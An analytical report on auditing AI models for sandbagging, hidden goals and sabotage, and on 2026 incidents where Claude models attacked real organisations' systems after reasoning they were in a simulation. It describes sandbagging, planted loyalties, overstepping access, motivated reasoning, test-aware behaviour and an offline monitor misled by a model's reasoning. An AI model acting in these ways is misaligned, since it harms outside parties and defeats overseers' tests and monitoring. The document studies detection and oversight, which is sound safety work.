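*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game about models that deliberately do badly on tests, which could lead a developer to underestimate how dangerous they are. One team prepared five models, including two sandbaggers, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. In the first phase, the second team wrongly flagged every model that was not sandbagging.

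The auditors put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three innocent models. They caught one sandbagger, Oak, but named the other, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. The 90% figures probably exaggerate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a correct accusation to count. Even so, one of the models they accused was a copy of a small Llama model they already had as a trusted reference, padded to look bigger. They suspected it because it was less capable than they expected for its apparent size.

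The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, which scored high on many of the tests and did so more consistently than any other model. The auditors did not rely on them, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. One innocent model scored high only because the auditors had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when they used a larger and more varied set. The probes did not work on Oak. The auditors discovered this when they told Oak to underperform and its probe scores did not rise, so they disregarded those scores.

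Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Features for programming errors and hedging were among the most active in the two sandbaggers, an apparent success. In the same tests on the original Llama 3.3, the most active feature was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model was not refusing anything. An auditor who saw that label on a model under investigation could easily have mistaken it for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

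In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer greatly improved its test results, which exposed it. The auditors also stopped suspecting one innocent model but now wrongly cleared Oak, so they classified two of the five models correctly. Their most effective method did not involve reading activations.

In an earlier trial, the same auditors had accused none of the three innocent models, which had no distracting habits. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on which innocent models the organisers include. Real models have many odd habits, so the harder trial, with distracting habits, is probably the better guide to real audits, although nobody designs a real model's habits to mislead auditors.

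### What internal tools add to conversation

Sheshadri and colleagues tested detection on a much larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With ordinary chat alone, it named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs.

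Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models with the stronger training against confession, these tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points. The best tool overall used only text. It had a second model write many different openings for the flawed model to continue, and the agent succeeded in 58% of runs with it.

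SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some cases. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation led the agent to ask about the subject. An activation oracle raised the number of successes to 14, and two text-only tools raised it to 15. On another model, which cheated on programming problems, the SAE showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

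Steering the models towards honesty made the audits worse. It often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Anyone relying on the confessions alone would have raised repeated false alarms.

Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model without one. A run also counts as a success if any of its ten guesses is right, so a successful run may include nine wrong guesses.

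Text-only methods can also fail badly. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five text-only techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditors knew whose interests the model served. False alarms were also common in one set of automated audits, where the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations and the same model without the planted loyalty gave them in 70%. Examining activations might help in a case like this, where the answers alone hardly distinguish the model with the flaw from the one without it.

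### Anthropic's tests of its own audit

Anthropic has also used model organisms to test the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two innocent versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs.

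The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the agent lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The study tested behavioural evidence, not feature readings, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide the sabotage.

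In its risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that auditing had succeeded in all but the latest of four exercises with model organisms. In that exercise, the audit did not detect that the model introduced bugs into code, which it did only under conditions Anthropic considers plausible in real use. Anthropic tolerated the miss because its staff were not using models in that way at the time, and because its monitoring caught both the harmful behaviour and the data used to train it. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's precautions as a whole, but it gives little reason to trust the audit. It also holds only while the monitoring works and staff don't start using the model differently.

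The earlier results were also more mixed than "succeeded" suggests. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. One of the three it missed was passive sandbagging on research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability and is one of the risks the update was meant to assess.

Since Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has run experiments on its models that suppress their evaluation awareness. It acknowledges having no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real. Outside research gives the method some support, but nobody has shown that it works in Anthropic's own setting.

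### How much a few models can show

These are the figures that a safety case could take from the exercises:

| Exercise | Flaws found | Innocent models accused | What internal tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, Haiku 3.5 | 3 of 4 teams, one model | None included | No separate figure |
| AI agent with NLA, Haiku 3.5 | 12–15% of attempts, one model | None included | At least 9 points |
| UK institute, phase one | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Probes were right about Cedar, but auditors did not rely on them |
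| UK institute, phase two | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | Training worked better |
| AuditBench, chat only | 35.5% of runs, 56 models | None included | From about +7 to −4 points, depending on the models |
| Overt saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Anthropic's latest exercise | 0 of 1 | No figure | No figure |

Most of the rates come from very few models. An audit that catches half of all saboteurs would catch all three in a sample of three one time in eight, and an audit that wrongly flags half of all innocent models would clear both in a sample of two one time in four. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate rates from their ten models and single team of auditors. AuditBench has nearly 900 runs for each set of tools, but all of them test the same 14 behaviours, and the main results come from one base model.

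The auditors in these games also judge a whole model, either deciding whether it is flawed or guessing its general habit. Most feature readings are a different kind of claim. For example, a system card may state that a model was hiding something when it wrote a particular line of code, and the rates from these games don't measure how often such statements are wrong.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

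The flaws in AuditBench came from a short extra round of training on 6,000 conversations or 40,000 invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of what a model represents. A flaw that emerged gradually from all of a model's training might be spread more widely and be harder to find. An auditor may therefore be detecting the recent training, using a method that would not work on a model without it.

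Some of the results fit this worry. The tool that had models continue pieces of text found the flaw in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, because continuing text is close to what that training taught them to do. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the NLA sometimes named the invented Oxford study, but a natural flaw is unlikely to come with a study that names and explains it.

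Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have noticed. The models may not even have represented themselves as underperforming, which would give a deception probe little to detect. A model that concluded on its own that it should fail a test might be easier to catch, or it might resist the auditors in ways these models did not. The published detection rates could therefore be too low or too high for such a model, so simply lowering them would not correct for the difference.

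The choice of model organisms also affects how useful tools that read a model's internals appear. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in clinical questions. Auditors who saw only the models' text did better when a model's chain of thought mentioned its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. If a test set consists of models that often mention their bias, text-only audits will look good and access to activations will add little. Developers most need the activations for models whose text doesn't mention the flaw, so results averaged over both kinds of model may not show how well an audit works on either kind.

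Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which way of planting a flaw best resembles the flaws of future models. They respond by testing each tool on flaws planted in many ways and distrusting any tool that works on only one kind. This guards against the most basic mistake, relying on a tool that only detects a particular training method, but it cannot show that any of the methods resembles natural training.

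In a test closer to natural training, Anthropic used realistic variants of its own training process to make four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned. According to Anthropic, the automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than the ordinary versions used for comparison. A brief human review then found deceptive behaviour in all four that would have set off a major investigation in a real release. The reviewers also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. This is the best evidence that the audit can find flaws that arise in something like normal training. It is again evidence about behaviour, and the results for the comparison models show how hard it can be to decide which models count as unflawed.

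Defenders of feature readings can also point to unplanted flaws whose cause the researchers later confirmed, such as the replies in Russian from an early version of Opus 4.6. These cases show that a reading can be right about such a flaw. They don't give an error rate, because that would require a record of all the readings that didn't lead to a confirmed cause.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted flaws carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. The paper measures a tool by how much better another model makes predictions with it than without it. Researchers can check predictions about behaviour on any model, including one without a planted flaw. The script-deletion test described earlier is one example. If researchers wrote down every prediction beforehand and counted the failures, they would have an error rate for the model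 they want to use, but only for claims about what it will do.

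## What Claude believed during the 2026 security incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain serious misbehaviour by Claude models, which had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models had no planted flaw, so there was no known answer to check an explanation against. Anthropic published its explanation on 30 July and withdrew much of it on 9 September.

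### The July explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the attacks to the models' mistake about where they were. The company wrote that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation" and called this kind of mistake arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If that is right, sealing the test environments would fix most of the problem.

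The evidence that the models believed this was what they had written, and some of it suggested otherwise. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real company's system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. Anthropic reported all this and added that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed.

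The July explanation claims both that the models thought their targets were simulated and that they attacked for that reason. Someone who takes a stranger's coat may honestly think it is his own, but if he would have taken it anyway, his mistake doesn't explain why he took it. Researchers can test the second claim by changing the evidence a model sees about whether its target is real and checking whether it still attacks.

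Anthropic published only six days after finding the incidents, and it later said that its wish to disclose them quickly had limited the analysis. But a quick statement can still be cautious. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a separate incident in its *Incident Report*. In its technical paper, which the programmer Willison quotes on his weblog, the institute described it as "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people".

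On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two alignment failures. One is motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence to keep a convenient belief. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company left open how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, and said it was examining their internal states to find out.

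In its full assessment on 9 September, Anthropic admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said it believed. It now held that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion allowed the model to continue. It did not claim that the models knew the truth and lied, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

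### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Most of the September assessment concerns Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried Anthropic most. These are the main results on whether the model took its surroundings for a simulation:

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the model read as signs of a real system | About 1% during the run | 79% when separate copies saw each output alone |
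| Replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real | 88% with added signs of reality | About 11% without them |
| Replays in which the model acted outside its test environment | About 45% with added signs of reality | About 45% without them |
| Positions where the T-lens showed hedging words | 11.6% in sentences calling the environment simulated | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Actions with a "this is real" signal from the NLA | 44 of 234 (19%) | None given |
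| Answers with a stable rationalisation signal from the NLA | 103 of 2,430 (4%) | None given |

For the first result, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received, without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated only three outputs as signs of the real internet. It described 72% of outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

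This comparison is a little unfair to the model. The copies had to answer a question that the model in the run could ignore, and they had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access. A model that has read such a prompt could reasonably take a realistic system for part of a simulation.

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of roughly 1,880, about 15% did, and almost none did when the model carried out the plan, even though signs that the environment was real had been accumulating. The prompt stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't explain this decline.

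Part of the decline may come from compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the transcript when the transcript grows too long. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. The answers probably depended a good deal on what the latest summary contained.

The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic described the reply as a private note that the operators would not see. In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it reverted to complete certainty that there was none. In 7%, it stopped or scaled down its actions. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when challenged and called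 the first figure a "lazy hedge".

The model's words and actions diverged most clearly when Anthropic replayed the run with altered evidence. Just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the target system was real, then let the model continue for five turns. It became far more likely to write that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

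This is strong evidence against the July account of why Mythos 5 attacked. If the model had attacked because it thought the target was simulated, making the target look real should have reduced the attacks. But when the output included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet, the model never carried out the attack by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 would stop if told plainly that it was about to do harm, but not if harm was only a strong possibility.

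Even a plain instruction soon became less effective. Anthropic inserted a message reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also affected how the model read new evidence. This is a problem for anyone who questions a model mid-task, because the question interrupts the momentum. The model may give a sensible answer and then behave differently a few turns later.

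### What the internal tools added

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. In sentences where the model called the environment simulated without hedging, the T-lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" only 3.4 percentage points more often than in the control. Even this difference may reflect doubt about something else, such as whether the model's next command would work.

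The NLA result is easier to interpret but less reliable. Of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, Anthropic found a "this is real" signal in 44. It counted only cases where the surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation, because the NLA might otherwise have repeated the text. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described an agent confirming that a real one had loaded.

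That precaution leaves another explanation open. NLAs sometimes invent details, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. Copies of Mythos 5 judged most of these outputs to be real when they saw them without the history. If an activation carried the details of a genuine payment page, the verbalizer could have inferred "real" from those details, whatever the model in the run had concluded. The early part of the run, when the environment was simulated, would be a useful control. If the NLA wrote "real" nearly as often there, the 19% would be very weak evidence of what the model believed.

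The rationalisation figure comes from the model's answers to follow-up questions, in cases where it reported that its actions were harmless. Anthropic had the NLA describe each answer five times and counted the answer only if at least three attempts showed signs of rationalisation at ten or more tokens, so a single chance invention could not meet the threshold. A typical sign was a description of the model "building a justification for continuing".

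Anthropic gives a benign explanation for this result. In these answers, the model was writing out an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task afterwards, so the NLA's description of the text may be quite accurate. But "rationalisation" also implies that the model reached its conclusion first and found the reasons later, which the text alone doesn't establish. Researchers could test this by collecting answers in which the model makes the same argument about exercises that really are simulated. If rationalisation appeared just as often in the NLA's output for those answers, the NLA would be responding to the form of the argument.

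Anthropic concluded that the internal evidence "weakly suggests" a mismatch between what Mythos 5 stated and its internal state. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had been firmer about the model's awareness of wrongdoing. A reader who dropped the word "weakly" would conclude that Claude knew it was attacking real systems. That claim would be as poorly supported as the July one, and it would err toward alarm.

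### The internal research model

Anthropic's most hopeful remarks in July, which it framed as cautious optimism, were about an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. The model had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped its attack without being told to. The September replays made this look lucky. When Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where the model had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. The model was responding to signs that the target was real, but not reliably.

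The model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and reached the wrong answer. It treated 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, compared with 66% when a separate copy judged each item alone. When Anthropic suggested that its reading had been biased, the model conceded this at least partly every time. Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of its answers at a comparable point in its own run.

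To look for knowing rationalisation, Anthropic asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it wrote that it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210. Anthropic then checked answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, and found no reliable signal.

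This result is better than the one for Mythos 5 because it has a comparison group, which shows that the NLA doesn't report rationalisation everywhere. But the comparison doesn't rule out the benign explanation. A model that has decided to stop writes no argument for continuing, so an NLA that only described the text would also report no rationalisation there.

The group may also have been too small to show much. Anthropic does not give its size. If it consisted of the 15 answers left over from the 225, a signal that appeared at the same rate of 10 in 210 would be absent from all of them with probability

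(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

so a result of zero would be about as likely as not even if the two groups were the same.

### Why Anthropic still relies on what models write

Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than tools that examine the model's internals. It explains that researchers have the most experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers, while the results of interpretability and replay experiments depend on implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. This preference is surprising because the same document withdraws a claim for relying on written reasoning. Anthropic concedes that written reasoning and follow-up answers are useful only if the model knows why it acted and reports it honestly, which the internal tools don't require.

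The preference for written reasoning over NLA descriptions is easier to defend for judging how a model argued than for judging what it believed. Anyone can read Mythos 5's argument about the year 2026 and see that it is bad, while a reader of an NLA description has to trust the NLA first. But long experience with a method doesn't make it accurate, and Anthropic had plenty of experience with written reasoning in July.

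The biggest improvement between July and September was the use of comparisons. Anthropic compared the model's judgements with and without the history, its answers in public and in private, and its actions with and without added evidence. It says it has the most confidence in results from such comparisons because they depend less on how strictly its AI graders judge. The comparisons that most weakened the July claim did not require access to the activations.

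A model's statement about its own belief deserves more weight if it stays the same when the question changes and if it predicts what the model will do. Mythos 5's statements about simulation did badly on both criteria. Opus 4.7's statements that it had permission did somewhat better. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, whereas further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, so its stated belief in permission did seem to affect its behaviour. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had, so the belief was a largely unexamined assumption.

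The July explanation fitted Opus 4.7 poorly from the start, because that model had written that its target was real. It also doesn't fit a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, that Anthropic found in August. That version never described its environment as simulated, though it treated the targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning.

Automated monitors can make the same mistake as the July analysis. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning could make monitors miss other incidents. The monitor caught the research model's incident, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written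 about it.

### The separate British incident

In the incident that the UK institute disclosed in August, Mythos 5 unsuccessfully targeted a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings before publishing separate analyses on 23 October.

The institute's analysis in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relies on the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and its answers to direct questions. The researchers took a compaction summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications that the developer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue while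 another AI system simulated the results of its actions, and in others they asked it directly about its situation.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. In Anthropic's experiment, a single plain statement was enough to close off the original route, but it appeared in the last output before the decision. In the British experiment, the clarifications were spread through a long summary, and the model had already begun its attack. The momentum effect may account for much of the difference.

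Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often continued in conditions where they answered that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A reported gap between what a model states and what it does therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

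The institute also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. It argued in 34% of its answers that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the developer was the intended solution, and it cited the year 2026 again in 12%. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of motivated reasoning. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. However, the researchers knew that the developer was real, and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a conclusion they know to be true.

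Anthropic studied the incident mainly through replays and other records. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined eight further runs and rated the case about as serious as the Mythos 5 incident in its September assessment. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

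### Why the newer models did better

Both organisations found that newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

An experiment in Anthropic's September assessment supports the company's explanation. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a larger set of alignment exercises, including some that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected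 they made the model lazy, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake. Because the experiment changed the training directly, it is better evidence than a comparison between different models. But Anthropic measured the result in simulated scenarios, so the extra training might also have made the model better at recognising tests.

The institute has evidence that recognizing a test affects how models behave. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. In replays of the original incident, Opus 5.5 generally held back when it suspected a test. The newer models' low attack rates are therefore weak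 evidence about how they behave when they don't suspect a test, although the results don't show that they would attack in that case.

In a similar simulated exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions than the institute did, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. A developer could quote either 33% or 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, depending on the test, but neither figure measures how often the model takes such actions in ordinary use. The newer models took these actions only after correctly writing that the environment was fake.

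Better training and greater awareness of tests may both have helped. Separating their effects would require either scenarios that the newer models take for ordinary work or experiments that suppress the models' suspicion that they are being tested. Such experiments have the problems already described for Anthropic's system cards.

### Counting the behaviour anyway

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Their main reason is that models made the same remark while attacking real people. They also cite OpenAI's report that its models showed simulation awareness in 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. In July, Anthropic had treated such remarks as a large part of the excuse for the attacks. Had it followed this advice, it would have counted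 the attacks as an alignment problem from the start, without having to decide what the models believed.

The rule could produce false alarms, because a model that correctly recognises a simulation may behave differently when real people are involved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the final step in 32% of the institute's scenarios, but in 89% of runs it correctly wrote that its results were fabricated. The institute therefore left Astra out of its main analysis of the July incident and allowed that the model might act differently in a real exercise. It still counted the attacks in the wider set of scenarios, because they went beyond the model's instructions whether or not anything was real. That seems a fair way to apply the rule, as long as nobody reads 32% as the rate at which Astra would attack real people.

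METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information. The institute is also giving METR its transcripts of the British incident. The review was still to come when XenoSpectrum reported on the two analyses in late October.

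## How much a safety case can rest on a feature reading

In July 2026, Anthropic based its view of its models' attacks almost entirely on a statement about what Claude believed. When the statement turned out to be too strong, little of that view was left. Evidence is load-bearing when the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A mistaken feature reading can undermine a safety case in the same way, depending on where the reading is used in the argument and what else supports the claim that relies on it.

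### Where a reading can sit in an argument

Suppose a company wants to let a model edit its software without a person approving each change. A small safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **The model can edit the software unsupervised with little risk of sabotage.**
  - The model has no aim that would lead it to sabotage the software.
    - Features for harmful intent stayed inactive in 10,000 working sessions.
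    - The model sabotaged nothing in 500 staged tests, even when researchers suppressed its features for recognising a test.
  - If the model did attempt sabotage, staff would catch it in time.
    - Every week, staff read the 50 sessions in which worrying features were most active.

Each piece of evidence involves a feature reading and has its own defeater, a reason that, if true, would undermine that evidence.

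The inactive features are direct evidence about the model's aims. But the SAE may never have learned a feature for the aim in question, which would defeat this evidence, just as SAEs failed to learn most of the rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. The 10,000 sessions would look the same in that case, so collecting more would not help. If the company had no other evidence about the model's aims, it would have to give up the claim.

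The main evidence is the model's good behaviour in the staged tests. The suppression experiment only answers the objection that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. It doesn't answer that objection if the model could still recognise them by a route the researchers did not suppress. The company would then have the same evidence as before the experiment, 500 good results that might not carry over to real work.

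The weekly review uses features only to choose which sessions people read. If the feature labelled "sabotage" responds to any mention of sabotage, staff will waste hours on harmless sessions about security, but they will still judge each session by what the model did in it. The bad label becomes dangerous when somebody treats the unread sessions as checked, because the company is then relying, probably without having decided to, on inactive features as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

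A reviewer can find which readings a safety case depends on by removing each one and checking which claims still follow. The reviewer should remove readings together if they could fail for the same reason. The inactive features and the suppression experiment, for example, are not fully independent support for the claim about aims, because both assume that the company found the right directions in the model's activations.

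### The 2024 sketch of a case built on features

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched a safety case that rests mainly on features. ASL-4 stands for AI Safety Level 4, a tier Anthropic had planned for more dangerous models but not yet defined. Grosse imagined a model whose developer could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe or sabotage its own safety tests. He did not present the sketch as company policy, and he used hypothetical evidence, assuming that the experiments would turn out well.

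The imaginary developer takes these steps:

1. It trains SAEs on every layer and lists concepts related to sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas. A weaker model, which has not set off any of the sabotage tests, labels the features. Experiments with prompts and steering add more candidates.
2. Staff sort the candidates. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may be active now and then in harmless text. Features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be.
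3. When a feature of high concern becomes active during use, the system ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
4. Before each test, the developer tells the model either that it is in unmonitored use or that this is a test, and steers features related to truth so that the model acts as if it believed the statement. The model should be no more capable when it takes the situation for real use, and it should still pass up every chance to misbehave.
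5. The developer never uses the features in training, so the model has no reason to learn to avoid them.

Grosse treated features as a detector and required the developer to measure how well it works, without assuming that features are the units in which a model computes. The developer builds three model organisms. In each one, at least one worrying feature must be active whenever the model misbehaves, and these features must stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off must also prevent the misbehaviour. A red team that knows the method but not the particular features then tries to build a misaligned model that gets past it.

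The sketch also has an answer to the problem of missing features. Suppose that it takes n_b training examples to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular context, and that an SAE needs n_f examples of something to learn a feature for it. An SAE trained on a random fraction p of the same data will see about p × n_b of the backdoor examples, so the developer needs

p ≥ n_f / n_b

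If a model needs 250 examples to learn a backdoor and an SAE needs 100 to learn a feature, the SAE has to train on 40% of the model's training data. If the SAE needs 300, even all of the data is not enough. Grosse expected natural flaws to need more examples than a deliberately designed backdoor, so an SAE that could catch the backdoor should catch them too. He conceded that the measurements might make the whole approach impractical.

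He also wrote that none of his sketches fully succeeds. One of his worries about this sketch was that suitable features of high concern may not exist, because a feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" should also be active when a model writes about Voldemort. Later results support this worry. For example, a switch tied to Mythos Preview's feature for unsafe code would have cut off refusals as well as risky actions.

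Later evidence also supports Grosse's other worries. He feared that a model's representations might drift during a long task until the features no longer detected its planning, and the Mythos 5 attack was long, developing over about 1,880 actions. His approach also requires that the red team never win. In Anthropic's latest exercise with a model organism, which did not test this method, the auditors missed the planted flaw.

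UK AISI describes using interpretability to remove misalignment as well as detect it, a use that Grosse excluded. A developer might reasonably want to do both, but would then need another way to check the model's aims, because the model may have learned to avoid the detector.

Anthropic has mostly kept to Grosse's rule about training. In its April 2026 risk update, it reports that it did not train Mythos Preview against any monitoring of activations. However, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to write its reasoning differently. Monitors also influence training indirectly, because Anthropic acts on what they find, for example by adding new training tasks.

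### What the risk reports take from a model's internals

Anthropic's real reports put much less weight on features than the sketch did. In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used "exploratory" interpretability work to support the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. It also supported that claim with the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of its ability to commit sabotage.

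In the update on Mythos Preview, the suppression experiment supports behavioural tests, as in the example above. Anthropic had to explain why the model's ability to recognise tests had not spoiled the assessment. Its main answer was that it had also monitored its staff's everyday use of the model, where there is no test to recognise. It used the suppression experiment mostly to cover extreme or hostile situations, which staff rarely create.

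Without the experiment, Anthropic could still argue from everyday use, but it would have much less evidence about extreme situations. Even with the experiment, that evidence is modest, partly because Anthropic did not apply suppression in its most realistic test environments.

Anthropic's overall assessment is also more reassuring than its detailed discussion. In the discussion, Anthropic reports that suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. In the overall assessment, it writes that suppression "did not show an increase in risk-relevant behavior". Both statements can be true, because helping a malicious user is not one of the kinds of sabotage the update covers. But a reader of only the overall assessment would not know that any bad behaviour had increased.

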